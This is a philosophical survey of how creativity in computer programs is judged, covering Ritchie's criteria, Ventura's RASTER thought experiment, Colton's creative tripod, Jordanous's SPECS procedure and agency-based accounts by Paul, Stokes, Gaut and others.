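WASP looks mediocre or quite accomplished depending on the assessor's cut-off, although the stanzas and the volunteers' scores do not change. At lower cut-offs, fewer stanzas count as untypical, and none of those are good. One sensible remedy is to take the cut-off from human work. Haenen and Rauchas used 3.87 out of 5, the average score their judges gave to melodies by human composers. Eight of the 21 melodies from their generator scored higher.

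For programs that learn from examples, Ritchie (2001) says the training set can reasonably serve as the inspiring set. CAN's inspiring set would be the paintings it trained on. Elgammal and colleagues' argument that CAN doesn't copy is an informal claim about the third ratio. However, an assessor can't identify the inspiring set by looking at a picture and has to know how the program was made. Ritchie's version of the product view is therefore wider than Amabile's, whose judges need only the works.

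A mathematical program called AM shows how much this extra knowledge can matter. Its author, Douglas Lenat, started it in set theory, and it moved to number theory, where it got its best results. The move looked like a creative decision. In 1984, Ritchie and F. K. Hanna reported that it resulted from knowledge that Lenat had carefully crafted and put into the program. Colton, Pease and Ritchie admit that this makes people less willing to call AM creative. AM's concepts were the same before and after the report, so the product can't have changed people's minds.

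They responded by defining "fine-tuning", which an assessor can check by removing one piece of knowledge from the program, running it again, and seeing which good outputs disappear. If some of the lost items were already in the inspiring set and none were new, that piece of knowledge served only to reproduce known results. The assessor doesn't need to follow the program's steps, which is why Ritchie thinks such checks respect his rule. But the check tests the program, so a panel looking only at finished works could not carry it out.

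Ritchie calls his criteria an initial draft of possible measures and denies that they form "a definite standard of creativity". Several of them conflict, since typical work scores high on some and untypical work scores high on others. He was unhappy that Gervás and others had treated the list as a 14-point checklist. He preferred that each assessor choose the measures that suit the case and argue for that choice. Some of the criteria aren't meant as evidence of creativity. The average typicality score, for example, only shows whether a poetry program is producing poems.

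### RASTER, a program that guesses

Ritchie noted that his scheme cannot distinguish random generation from any other method. Dan Ventura (2008), in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, built a thought experiment on that gap. He knew that Ritchie had made no claim that the criteria were sufficient for creativity, and he wanted to find out what would happen if somebody treated them that way. His imaginary program is RASTER, short for Ridiculous Artist Supporting Thought Experiment Realization. Its task is to make black-and-white pictures of recognizable scenes, and it works like this:

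1. Fill a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with black and white at random.
2. Pick a random picture from the web and reduce it to black and white.
3. Measure how much the two differ. If the difference is small enough, output the random grid. Otherwise start again.

Ventura uses a single score, how recognizable the scene is, for both typicality and quality. He gives RASTER no inspiring set because, he argues, the web pictures play no part in generating the grids. If the permitted difference is tiny, everything RASTER outputs is a recognizable scene, so its average quality and its share of good outputs both approach 1. Its share of non-copies is also 1, because the inspiring set contains nothing to copy. The other fifteen criteria are excluded. Nine of them repeat one of these three, and one is undefined without an inspiring set. Another, the share of typical pictures that are good, is always 1 because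 typical and good now mean the same thing. The last four are zero because a picture cannot be both good and untypical when one score measures both. RASTER passes all three criteria that apply to it, and Ventura argues that it also meets Colton's three conditions on process.

Yet RASTER fills its grids at random. Each grid has 157,500 pixels, so the chance of matching one given picture exactly is one in 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰, a number with more than 47,000 digits. Allowing one pixel in ten to be wrong improves the odds only to about one in 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰.

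The originality score is open to a fair objection. RASTER's successful pictures are near-copies of pictures on the web, and they count as new only because Ventura left the inspiring set empty. A critic could say that the web pictures determine which grids survive, and so shape the output just as a training set would. If the critic is right, and near-copies count as copies, the score falls from 1 to 0. Ventura anticipates part of this objection and notes that RASTER could also reject grids that come too close to a web picture. Ritchie's informal description of the inspiring set doesn't settle whether the web pictures belong in it.

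Ventura then improved the program. The new version, iRASTER, has a real inspiring set of example pictures and makes its grids by recombining and altering them, which should be much faster than starting from noise. iRASTER passes six of the seven criteria that now apply. It fails only the one that measures how much of the inspiring set it reproduces, because it doesn't copy the examples.

Ventura is certain that RASTER isn't creative, and he proposes two repairs that would exclude it. One is to require variety, meaning that a creative system should satisfy a good proportion of the whole list of criteria. RASTER satisfies 3 of the 18 (about 0.17), and iRASTER satisfies 6 (about 0.33). But Ritchie's scheme does not penalize a program for criteria that don't apply to it. If the assessor counts only the criteria that apply, RASTER satisfies 3 out of 3 and iRASTER 6 out of 7, so the more ridiculous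 program gets the higher score. Ventura concedes that on this reading RASTER is "creative in as many ways as we have to measure it". Requiring variety therefore doesn't help much unless someone first explains which criteria a program must be judged by.

The other repair is to measure efficiency. Ventura suggests a nineteenth criterion, the number of finished works divided by the total number of finished and discarded works. RASTER would score practically zero. But a photographer who keeps 10 frames out of 400 would score 0.025, while a mediocre one who publishes every snapshot would score 1. A reviewer of Ventura's paper proposed tying efficiency to value, so that the longer a work takes, the better it has to be. This would penalize the selective photographer less.

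An efficiency test excludes RASTER, but for an odd reason. On an unimaginably fast computer, the program would produce each picture in a respectable time, although it would still be guessing. The ratio of kept to discarded works avoids that problem because it takes into account what happened before the finished work existed. Ritchie might accept this measure, since he allows external facts about a person's work, such as the time taken. Amabile's judges have no access to the discarded drafts and, on her account, don't need them. Adopting the ratio, which is the best of these solutions, therefore means giving up the product view's simplest claim, that the work alone is enough. Ventura was less certain about iRASTER. He thought it might still fail a reasonable test of efficiency, but he did not rule out that it was creative.

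A supporter of the product view can also accept the result but apply it only to the work. If a RASTER picture of a harbour were included among thirty others, Amabile's judges would score it in the same way as the others, and her procedure doesn't require anyone to apply the score to the machine. This position is consistent, but it gives up premise 3, which is about makers.

Pearson and colleagues call the product view coherent but too far from how experts and laypeople use the word "creative", since hardly anyone would call a person creative for making a fine painting by accident. Supporters who want to credit the maker have to answer this objection. Ritchie cannot easily dismiss it, because he holds that any formal definition of creativity must stay close to the word's ordinary use.

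## The view that how a work was made must count

On the process view, the painter who makes a fine painting by accident earns no credit for creativity because of how the painting came about. Simon Colton reached this view by building two programs. He judged each new version of HR, which works in pure mathematics, only by what it produced. Given only the ability to multiply, HR could conjecture within ten minutes that odd refactorable numbers are always perfect squares. (A number is refactorable if the count of its divisors divides it. Nine is refactorable because it has three divisors, 1, 3 and 9, and three divides nine.) Judging by output worked well for HR because the conjecture is true however HR arrived at it, but it didn't work well for his painting program, The Painting Fool. In *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton (2008) reports that people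 looking at paintings do not strictly separate a picture from the way the artist made it, and he argues that an assessor shouldn't either.

### Two paintings of dots

Colton imagines an art lover at an exhibition called "Dots 2008", where two artists each show a canvas of dots that look randomly arranged. One artist explains that every dot stands for a friend. Its colour shows how the artist feels about that friend, and its position shows how close the two of them are. The other artist says their own dots are random. A week later the art lover comes back with a companion to buy the painting about friends, but neither artist is there and he can't remember which canvas it was. His companion says he may as well pick either, since they look alike, but he is inconsolable and buys neither.

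Colton thinks the art lover is reasonable. The canvases look alike, so whatever he wanted isn't visible on either, and a panel using Amabile's method would presumably miss it. Colton explains the preference with Ritchie's own idea that a method can count as an abstract artefact. He thinks the art lover sees more creativity in turning friendships into dots than in dabbing at random. But judges can credit a method only if they are told what it was.

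The story is weaker evidence about creativity than about value. People pay more for a guitar that a famous musician owned, though they don't think it is better made. Also, the art lover never watched either artist paint. He relied on what they told him, so he would have wanted the random dabber's canvas just as much if the dabber had invented a touching story.

Elton (1993), in *Towards Artificial Creativity*, imagines historians discovering that Bach was tone deaf. He had run experiments on listeners, worked out a theory of which compositions people enjoy, and written his music by filling the gaps in the theory with throws of dice. The music would be the same, but Elton would call this Bach a fine research psychologist and deny that he was musically creative, because he had no judgement about which musical ideas worked.

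Elton therefore divides creative work into generation and evaluation, and holds that generation alone is never creativity. One of his examples is Brian Eno, who said he produced a hundred times as much music as he released. Ventura's ratio of finished to total works would give Eno only about 0.01, yet on Elton's account much of Eno's artistic work is choosing what to release. A defender of the fictional Bach could reply that he evaluated his theory by testing it on listeners. Elton allows that judging one's method can sometimes be enough, so the case is less clear than it looks.

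### The vicious circle

If beliefs about the making of a picture affect how much people like it, software starts at a disadvantage. Colton describes a vicious circle:

1. People presume that software can't be creative.
2. They therefore think less of the pictures it makes.
3. They take the poor pictures as proof that the software isn't creative.

Blind rating would keep the presumption from affecting how people judge the pictures. Colton rejects it because it also hides how the pictures were made, which he thinks should count. He would rather tell people where each picture came from and ask which they would buy, though he concedes that the machine would have lost when he was writing. He proposes changing the presumption by telling audiences what the software does.

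How serious the circularity is depends on whether people rate work lower when they believe a machine made it. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, call the evidence for this bias patchy. A small 2006 study of music found the bias, but several later studies found little of it overall.

### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Colton collected the complaints people make about programs and turned them into three requirements, to decide what to tell audiences. A painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would never produce anything of value, and one without imagination would at best produce pastiches. He calls skill, appreciation and imagination the legs of a "creative tripod", because software needs all three to support the perception that it is creative. The programmer, the program and the viewer can each contribute to each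 leg, but only the program's contribution bears on whether the program is creative.

AARON fails the test because, although Colton grants it skill and imagination, it could not judge the value of its own pictures. Harold Cohen looked through them each morning and chose which to keep. NEvAr, an evolutionary art program, passes when it runs without a user, because it scores its own pictures with a formula called a fitness function.

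Colton's main example is The Painting Fool, to which his team added one quality at a time. For skill, they had it make nine pictures of cities and buildings in simulated acrylics, pencils, pastels, charcoals and chalks. For appreciation, it painted 222 portraits of the actress Audrey Tautou from the film *Amélie*, each expressing an emotion. The team had tagged about fifty painting styles with emotion words, so "happy" produced vivid colours and slapdash brushwork. They then added a vision program that detects a person's emotion in a short video clip, so nobody had to type the emotion word.

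For imagination, they used HR to invent scoring rules for city skylines, and the software evolved a skyline to suit each rule. Colton and Wiggins describe how one of the ten rules, which favoured more buildings in the centre, led to a scene with buildings standing on top of one another. Colton admitted in 2008 that The Painting Fool did not yet show all three qualities at the same time, so it wasn't creative by his own test.

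Colton, Cook and colleagues, in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, describe a more ambitious version, which painted about a hundred visitors to a Paris gallery in 2013. All day the program scored Guardian articles as positive or negative. The average for the last ten articles put it in one of six "moods", which determined how it painted. Sitters usually took home their portrait with a commentary that described the intended effect and assessed whether the portrait had achieved it. In its most negative mood the program sometimes sent the sitter away without a portrait, citing a depressing phrase from an article and adding that it had used no random numbers. The team avoids random numbers because, in their experience, people lose interest when they learn that a surprise was due to chance.

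### What the field's definition leaves out

Colton and Wiggins include the process view in their definition of computational creativity as a field. They define it as the study of systems that take on certain responsibilities and "exhibit behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". "Responsibilities" excludes tools such as Photoshop, where the user makes the creative decisions. "Behaviours" covers what a system does, so its pictures are only part of the evidence.

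Colton and Wiggins deliberately leave value out of their definition, although the psychologists' standard definition requires the output to be valuable. A program might invent its own standard of what makes a good picture, and an assessor with a fixed standard could not give it credit for that. They prefer to speak of the impact of a creative act. They hope that the field will produce valuable things, but they don't make that a condition.

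They also describe how the quality of a program's work can fall as the program becomes more creative. Suppose a program writes a thousand poems and its programmer publishes the best one. Readers may admire the poem, but the programmer chose it, and a poet who can't judge its own work, they write, "is no poet at all". If the programmer leaves the choice to the program, the published poems will probably get worse, even though the program is doing more of the creative work. They call this the latent heat effect, after the way melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. They say this happened with their newspaper poetry program. A simple version that filled in templates wrote what people would regard as better poems than the later version, which made its own templates, chose its own aesthetic measure and wrote a commentary.

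The latent heat effect is a problem for the argument from ratings. If Colton and Wiggins are right, a program's ratings can fall while its creativity rises, and a developer who wants high ratings has a reason to keep making the decisions instead of leaving them to the program.

### Who counts as unbiased

The definition leaves the judgement to unbiased observers, so a lot depends on who they are. Colton and Wiggins were worried about people who had already decided that machines can't be creative. But bias can also favour the machine. In December 2013 Colton and colleagues entered two games designed by the program ANGELINA in Ludum Dare, a contest in which people build video games in a short time and rate one another's entries. They announced that software had made *To That Sect* but concealed this for *Stretch Bouquet Point*.

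| Placing among 780 entries | *To That Sect* (disclosed) | *Stretch Bouquet Point* (concealed) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 500 | 551 |
| Innovation | 282 | 525 |
| Mood | 180 | 479 |
| Humour | 403 | 318 |

The games were different, and 70 people rated one while only 26 rated the other, so the placings can't isolate the effect of disclosure. Still, the team saw nothing particularly innovative in *To That Sect* and concluded that reviewers had given the game credit for ANGELINA's novelty.

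Colton and colleagues also hold a theory of creativity that makes "unbiased" hard to define. They compare creativity to colour as the philosopher John Locke understood it, a quality that depends on the perceiver. They also call creativity "essentially contested", meaning that people never stop disputing how the concept should be used. They think that an authority, such as the director of the Tate galleries, can sometimes make an artist creative by declaring the artist to be so.

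A biased thermometer departs from the true temperature, but if creativity depends on what observers perceive, it is unclear what a biased observer departs from. Defining unbiased observers as those who consider only what a system does, and not what it is made of, would disqualify a philosopher who has an argument that creativity requires conscious intentions and no prejudice against machines. A definition of creativity that relies on unbiased observers therefore can't settle the dispute between the process view and the agency condition, because anyone applying it has to take a side when choosing the observers.

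Colton and colleagues take their title from acid drops and teardrops, which look the same but affect people very differently. They think a computer's poem and a person's poem also affect people very differently, even if they match letter for letter, and they suggest a separate name for the computer's kind, such as "a-poems". If they are right, a reader who likes a poem less after learning that a machine wrote it may be responding to a real difference, and calling this bias is a mistake.

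### Measuring creativity separately from quality

Anna Jordanous, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, avoids asking for a single verdict on creativity. Her *Creativity vs quality* (2018) accepts the standard definition's claim that quality is necessary for creativity, but argues that it isn't sufficient and that researchers keep measuring quality and reporting it as creativity. One team proposed a creativity metric for a program that harmonizes music. The metric compared the program's harmonies with music the program already had on file, and closer matches scored higher. Jordanous calls it a measure of correctness.

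Her 2011 survey covered 75 programs whose makers had presented them as creative. In 26 cases (35 percent), the makers discussed how creative the program was. In 32 (43 percent), they assessed only quality or accuracy, and in three of those they said they were assessing creativity. Sixteen programs had no evaluation, and the makers of the remaining one assessed what they had learned for future research.

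When Jordanous asked people how creative various systems were, one admitted to "really struggling" to tell liking a piece from thinking it creative. Another doubted that a computer could be creative at all, so they kept judging the results by how much they liked them. These answers suggest that asking the CAN viewers about creativity wouldn't have helped much without some guidance on what the word meant.

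Jordanous provides that guidance in a procedure called SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems. As Jordanous (2011), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, sets it out, a researcher has to:

1. State a definition of creativity that the system should satisfy, both in general and for its own domain.
2. Turn that definition into explicit standards.
3. Test the system against the standards and report the results.

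For the general definition, Jordanous analysed the words that academics from many disciplines use when writing about creativity, and found 14 components. They include originality, value, variety and experimentation, independence, social interaction, and "intention and emotional involvement".

Jordanous tried the procedure on four programs that improvise music. For the domain part of the definition, she could draw on findings that human improvisers value communication among the players and with the audience more than correct notes. In a program that proves theorems, correctness would matter far more. Musicians received some training in how to think about creativity, information about how the four programs worked, and examples of the programs' music. They then rated each program on all 14 components. Jordanous doesn't add the ratings together, so each program gets a profile of strengths and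 weaknesses that its developer can use to decide what to improve.

She found that four components matter a great deal in every domain she compared: originality, value, producing results, and spontaneity with subconscious processing. The first two make up the standard definition of creativity, so her finding gives that definition some support. But it is hard to see how anyone could rate a program's subconscious processing from a recording.

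SPECS requires researchers to state their standards before testing, but it doesn't determine which standards are right. Two teams can both follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions about the same program if one gives great weight to intention and the other ignores it.

### Turing-style tests for art

In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Researchers in the arts usually drop the questioning and show people finished works by humans and machines, as in the CAN study, then ask who made each one. Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins proposed this approach for music because it makes claims about a program falsifiable, and in their experiments listeners picked out machine compositions that were too strange or too predictable. They limited the claim to creativity within an established style. That still includes a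 lot of creative work, since most great symphonies are by composers who did not invent the form.

Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, give five arguments against using such tests:

- Being identifiable is no defect. A developmental psychologist can often tell the age of the child who made a drawing, and nobody thinks less of the child's creativity for that.
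- Judges need the context that the test hides. A poetry reviewer said that she would find a certain poem about childbirth rather mediocre from a mother but insightful from a man.
- The test rewards tricks, such as adding a random wobble to a line so that it looks hand-drawn.
- It encourages pastiche, since the safest way to pass for a human painter is to copy human paintings.
- In a proper version with questions, it is too hard to be useful, because no program of the time was anywhere near passing.

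The point about pastiche is the most damaging to the CAN study, and Elgammal and colleagues acknowledged it, granting that a perfect copyist would do better than CAN on the artist-or-computer question. The last argument is weaker now, because a current chatbot with an image generator will respond fluently to Pease and Colton's sample requests, such as "Draw something warm" and "Who or what has influenced your work?" That makes their worry about tricks more pressing, since a system can easily give a fluent account of influences it doesn't have.

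Their alternative has two parts. The first, the FACE model, describes what a system creates, which may be an expression (a particular picture), the concept behind it, an aesthetic by which to judge it, or framing (an explanation of the work). For example, one drawing shows a man coming out of the water and, turned upside down, the same man drowning. The drawing is the expression, and the concept is the idea of a picture that makes sense both ways up. The aesthetic is the view that multiple meanings are good in art, and the framing is the artist's account of why he drew it. A system can also invent a new method for producing any of the four, which gives eight kinds of creative act. One suggestion is to call a program more creative the more kinds it performs.

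The other part, the IDEA model, measures the effect on an audience. Each person reports a change in well-being, w, from −1 to 1, and the mental effort spent on the work, from 0 to 1. With n people whose average change in well-being is m,

popularity = (1/2n) Σ (1 + w)

divisiveness = (1/n) Σ |w − m|

Suppose ten people see a picture and feel nothing, so every w is 0. Its popularity is 0.5 and its divisiveness is 0. Another picture delights five of them (w = 1) and appals the other five (w = −1). Its popularity is also 0.5, but its divisiveness is 1. A study that published only average liking would show no difference between the two pictures. If everyone also spent 0.8 units of effort on the divisive picture, it would score (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 on opinion forming, which Pease and Colton define as the average of divisiveness and effort.

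IDEA is a better way to use ratings, but it still measures the audience's response, and it would give the same figures if the work had come about by accident. FACE assesses the maker, but according to Lamb and colleagues, Jordanous found that it ranked the improvisation programs in the opposite order to other methods. That doesn't show which method is wrong, but a developer who relied on FACE would have chosen a different program as the best.

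### How far to trust the field's evaluations

Lamb and colleagues criticize how researchers test their programs. Many researchers make up a new questionnaire for their study, with items such as "interestingness" or whether the respondent would use the picture as desktop wallpaper, and give little justification for the choice. In tests of several sets of criteria, people's answers on different items were not independent, so a questionnaire with ten items may measure only two or three things. The only scale that Lamb and colleagues knew to have passed a proper test of validity was for tools that help people create.

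The choice of raters is a bigger problem. People without expertise in a field agree poorly with one another about creativity, and their judgements usually don't correlate with those of experts. In one study by Lamb's team, novices' judgements ran in the opposite direction to experts'. The team recommends using experts, guiding them in judging a machine, and never pooling them with novices. Researchers often don't do this because experts are expensive and hard to find. Novices are a sensible choice if the aim is to entertain novices, but their ratings then measure entertainment rather than creativity.

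More recent studies haven't settled on one method. In 2026, Song and Elgammal asked people directly for a creativity score, a question that had confused Jordanous's raters. In Pennanen and colleagues' robot study, ratings depended on how much of the process people saw, so a study that shows people only finished pictures might get different ratings if it also showed how they were made.

### Seeming creative and being creative

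The most obvious objection to Colton's tripod is that it is too easy to satisfy. The computer scientist Oliver Bown complained that terms like "imagination" have no clear definition here and so "cannot be distinguished from trivial pseudo-versions of themselves". A programmer can add something vaguely related to imagination and declare the requirement met. Ventura did this on purpose with RASTER, crediting it with imagination for searching at random and with appreciation for comparing its grids with web pictures. The same objection applies to The Painting Fool, whose appreciation of emotion in 2008 was largely a list, written by people, that matched emotion words to painting styles.

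Colton, Pease and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Groups in Computational Creativity Research and Practice*, reply that critics have misread the requirements. A program that lacks the required behaviours will be called "uncreative", but having them doesn't earn it the label "creative". They also add learning, intentionality, accountability, innovation, subjectivity and reflection, which brings the list to nine. They suggest that people may eventually run out of good reasons to call a program uncreative and choose to call it creative.

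This reply means RASTER is no longer a counterexample, but it gives up the sufficient condition Colton stated in 2008, that software "should be considered creative" if people perceive it as having all three qualities. Under the later version, nothing a program does is enough. The longer list also does not answer Bown, because each of the six additions can have a trivial version of its own.

A related objection is that appearing to have skill, appreciation and imagination differs from having them. Colton and colleagues could reply that if creativity, like colour, exists only for perceivers, its appearance can't be wrong. But the appearance of colour can be wrong. A white wall looks red under a red lamp and is still white, because people know which conditions to trust. The equivalent for creativity would presumably be an observer who knows what the program did. If so, Colton's call for disclosure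 is sound, provided that the disclosure is accurate.

Yet Colton and colleagues also want software to write stories about its work that "may involve fictions". Human artists also embellish their working lives, but nobody doubts that those lives exist. The Painting Fool's announcement that it was in a negative mood accurately reported an average of ten scores. A sitter who thought the program felt gloomy was mistaken, and so was any credit for creativity given on that basis.

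It is harder to answer Ritchie's charge of circularity, that building a favoured mechanism into a definition decides the result in advance. Colton can reply that many mechanisms might provide appreciation. A program could learn its standards from viewers, receive them from its programmer or invent them, and researchers can still investigate which works best. This reply holds in principle, but Colton called NEvAr creative largely because it contains a fitness function, so his verdict cannot help to establish whether fitness functions make programs more creative.

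A better reply is to score the process and the product separately and publish both scores. This greatly weakens the charge, because a program that scores well on process can still score badly on quality. Colton and Wiggins reported that the more sophisticated version of their own poetry program wrote worse poems. They could not have found this result, which they call the latent heat effect, if their definition had guaranteed success.

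## The view that only an agent with intentions can be creative

A machine can meet all of Colton's requirements. He credited NEvAr with appreciation because it contains a fitness function, and he didn't have to ask whether it wanted its pictures to be good. Defenders of the agency condition think that question is necessary. In *Attributing Creativity*, the philosophers Paul and Stokes accept that a creative product must be new and valuable, and add that it must come from a process that depends non-trivially on its maker's intentional agency. An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to.

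An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why being an agent isn't enough for creativity. A snowboarder crosses fresh powder and unknowingly leaves tracks that form a pleasing new pattern when viewed from high above. The snowboarder is an agent but didn't intend to make a pattern, so on this view the pattern isn't creative. Intention isn't enough either, since a painter can intend to make good work but lack the talent to make anything of value.

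Paul and Stokes also argue that anyone who uses the word "creative" properly is making a claim about how the thing came about. "That painting is creative" is short for something like "that painting resulted from a creative process". Suppose a walker calls a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach creative, then learns that the wind and waves put them there. She can still find it beautiful, but she has to take back "creative". If this is right, a blind rater who gives a CAN picture a high score for creativity has already assumed that an agent made it, so the score is no evidence that the program is an agent.

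### The spilled paint

In Berys Gaut's best-known argument for the agency condition, a visitor walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition, yet Gaut denies that the visitor was creative, because the result was pure luck. Pearson and colleagues, who reject the condition, agree with him about this case.

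They disagree about what it shows. The visitor didn't intend to paint anything, but also had no control over the paint and couldn't do it again. Either the missing intention or the luck might explain the verdict. Suppose instead that the visitor had come to the studio to paint something beautiful, and tripped while reaching for a brush. The visitor now has the right intention, but the painting is still a fluke, and most people would presumably still not credit the visitor with creativity. So luck can rule out creativity even when the intention is there. Testing whether a missing intention also rules it out requires a case with neither luck nor intention.

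Gaut, who defends this view, gives examples including an oyster that produces a new pearl and a tree that grows an elegant and distinctive canopy. Neither result is a fluke, but he says that neither the oyster nor the tree is creative. Paul and Stokes, who also defend the view, imagine a world whose inhabitants make the equivalents of artworks and inventions by instinct, as easily as people breathe, without intending any of it. They hold that this world contains no creativity.

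This example supports the condition better than the spilled paint does, but people's reactions to it are likely to vary. An oyster does much the same thing every time, which is a reason not to call it creative, whatever one thinks about agency. If the instinctive people produced a new kind of novel every year, quite unlike the last, it would be much less obvious that they weren't creative. Paul and Stokes admit that such worlds are hard to fill in coherently and that none of their arguments is conclusive alone, but they think the arguments together make a strong case.

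### Praise and credit

According to Paul and Stokes, the reason for requiring agency is that to call someone creative is to praise them, and it makes no sense to praise someone who isn't responsible for what they did. Responsibility requires agency, so creativity does too. Gaut agrees, writing that "we do not praise anything other than agents and their products". On this argument, a program that makes a fine picture doesn't deserve praise for it, just as a camera doesn't.

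The obvious counterexamples do little to weaken the position. People praise wine, but a defender can say they are really praising the winemaker. People also speak warmly of the view from a hill, but that is closer to admiration than praise, since nobody thinks the hill deserves credit.

A bolder response is to accept that something can be creative without deserving praise. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, think that evolution is creative, and they accept that it has "nowhere to pin medals of praise". They argue that little is lost, because people can still respond to its products with surprise, awe and a wish to know how they came about. Pearson and colleagues make a smaller change. They think "creative" expresses approval, which counts as praise when directed at a person but not at a machine. A defender of the view that creativity requires intentions can fairly reply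 that this changes the meaning of the word to suit the machine.

Wicked creativity is a harder problem for the praise argument. People talk about creative accounting and creative methods of torture without commending either. Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, so a torture device can be creative if it is good as a torture device. That seems reasonable, but it suggests that "creative" gives a person credit for a piece of work, which is less than praise. People give credit more freely than praise. They say that a chess program found a brilliant move, and they don't mean that the programmer found it. The argument excludes machines if "creative" implies full praise, but that reading fits the torturer badly. Taking the word to imply only credit solves this problem, but then the argument may not exclude machines.

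### Sunsets and *Guernica*

Paul and Stokes also appeal to how people talk. If someone says "That sunset is creative", listeners will usually take it as nonsense, though sunsets can be beautiful or breathtaking. A sunset has causes, so Paul and Stokes conclude that the sentence fails because the sunset has no agent behind it. They also say that anyone who claimed "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" would be misunderstanding the word "creative". They find the same fault in calling Einstein's special theory of relativity creative while denying him credit for it.

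Paul and Stokes support this with an imaginary conversation in front of Jackson Pollock's *White Light*. Maggie calls the painting creative and Phil asks why. She will probably mention its novel features, but Paul and Stokes think she is much more likely to describe how Pollock laid the canvas on the floor, moved around on it, and dripped and threw the paint, and to say that he wanted the painting to express his gestures. They argue that because people justify calling something creative by describing the process, the process must be part of what "creative" means. But much of Maggie's answer describes a method, so it would support Colton's view just as well. Paul and Stokes concede that some of their arguments may support other process requirements equally well.

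The argument from usage has held up less well than the others. Some people would object to the sentence "The chatbot's poem is creative, but no one is responsible for it," but few would be baffled by it, as they would be if someone called a sunset creative. Pearson and colleagues suggest that appeals to usage may have been sound when philosophers made them, mostly before "creative AI" became a common phrase, and that usage has since changed.

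Defenders can reply that the new usage is a mistake, because people either forget to check whether the machine has intentions or wrongly imagine that it does. The psychologist Mark Runco takes the second view, writing that it makes no sense to believe that machines have intentions, though people may attribute intentions to them. Pearson and colleagues answer that several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions, so the usage can't all be confusion. That is true, but a few philosophers with theories to defend are poor evidence of what ordinary speakers imagine, which surveys would have to establish. Paul and Stokes draw "no strong metaphysical conclusion" from their sentences.

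### Flair, with and without an agent

Gaut develops the condition with what he calls flair. In Paul and Stokes's summary, someone who acts with flair has a purpose, understands the field instead of applying information by rote, judges whether a rule suits the case at hand, and evaluates the work along the way, knowing when to continue, change course or stop. Currie and Turner illustrate it with Georges de Mestral, a Swiss engineer who became fascinated in 1941 by the way burrs clung to his trousers and his dog, and spent about eight years developing Velcro. He had a definite aim, switched from cotton to nylon because cotton wore out too quickly, and could tell when he had finished.

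CAN's discriminator is a rough counterpart to evaluation, but Elgammal and colleagues grant that CAN doesn't understand art, so it lacks flair in Gaut's sense. In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Helliwell concludes that AI can achieve flair, provided that skill can take the place of understanding. She reaches this conclusion despite two possible obstacles. Skill may not be separable from understanding, and flair may require agency, in which case no amount of skill would give flair to a machine that isn't an agent.

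Currie and Turner propose a version of flair that needs no agent. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the horned dinosaurs that include *Triceratops*, which evolved an extraordinary variety of nose horns, brow horns and neck frills. They find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in evolution. It combines, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule, and it explores, as selection moves a population towards forms that suit its surroundings. Occasionally it transforms, as when many-celled bodies appeared and made much larger organisms possible. They think evolution is unlike spilled paint because selection responds to the environment, even though mutation may be random.

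Currie and Turner also use one of Gaut's own distinctions against him. Gaut says that imagination is a vehicle for creativity, meaning that people are often creative by means of it, but that this doesn't mean creativity requires it. Currie and Turner say the same about goals and understanding. They argue that people are creative by means of them but that evolution is creative without them.

Gaut would reply that if creativity doesn't require agency, the oyster, the tree and even the tectonic movements that produce diamonds are all creative. Currie and Turner accept much of this. In their second, more radical account, a process is creative if it produces things worth engaging with aesthetically and learning about the process deepens that engagement. They allow that this may make geological processes creative, and they say that the paint spill was creative too, although nobody deserves praise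 for it. That is a serious drawback, since the spill was the one case on which Gaut and his critics had agreed. Their evolutionary version of flair is the better account because it avoids this.

A defender might instead say that there are two concepts of creativity, one for agents and one for everything else. Currie and Turner weakly favour a single concept, but they would count this as a major concession. The concession wouldn't help the argument from ratings much. If a process can be creative in the way that evolution is, then creativity in that sense is not a sign of intelligence, and premise 4 fails even if premise 3 holds.

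### Artists without a plan

Another objection is based on how artists work. Pearson and colleagues report that Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan both argue that most artists aren't usually pursuing conscious intentions when they create. They often have no clear idea of what they are making, and can't explain afterwards how they made it. If creativity required a conscious plan, a lot of admired human art would not count as creative, just as machine art would not.

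Gaut doesn't require a plan, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he holds that a creative act must be partly spontaneous, so that the creator starts out ignorant of the end, the means or both. Someone who follows an exact plan is carrying out a procedure. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* describes creative people's intentions as "aspirational aims", such as making a beautiful painting or an insightful poem, which they can hold without being able to describe what would fulfil them. Pollock fits this account. He claimed to paint in a kind of trance, and he left handprints, footprints and cigarette butts on the canvas, but Paul and Stokes point to photographs of him squinting at the painting with a furrowed brow as evidence that he was assessing it as he went.

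This reply works, but it makes the condition easier for a machine to meet. "Make a beautiful painting" is also roughly what a user types into an image generator. A defender of the view who accepts such a vague aim from a painter needs a reason other than vagueness to deny that a program working towards the same result has that aim.

The reply also affects who else might be the creator. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, note that people may call the programmers creative, and perhaps the users who wrote the prompts, while refusing to call the program creative. Pearson and colleagues object that none of these people can accurately envision what the system will produce. But Pollock couldn't fully envision his paintings either, so lack of foresight can't disqualify them. Pearson and colleagues also make a better objection, that the typical user contributes very little.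 Someone who types six words and accepts the first picture has done less than a patron who commissions a portrait and asks for changes.

### Curiosity, authenticity and virtue

Other writers require something more specific than agency. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, the philosopher Brainard argues that creativity requires curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods such as knowledge and understanding. She grants that current AI models may have a claim to novelty and value, but holds that they lack both agency and curiosity. An image generator, for example, isn't trying to find anything out. The requirement fits a physicist better than someone making up a joke, unless wanting to see whether the joke will work counts as curiosity.

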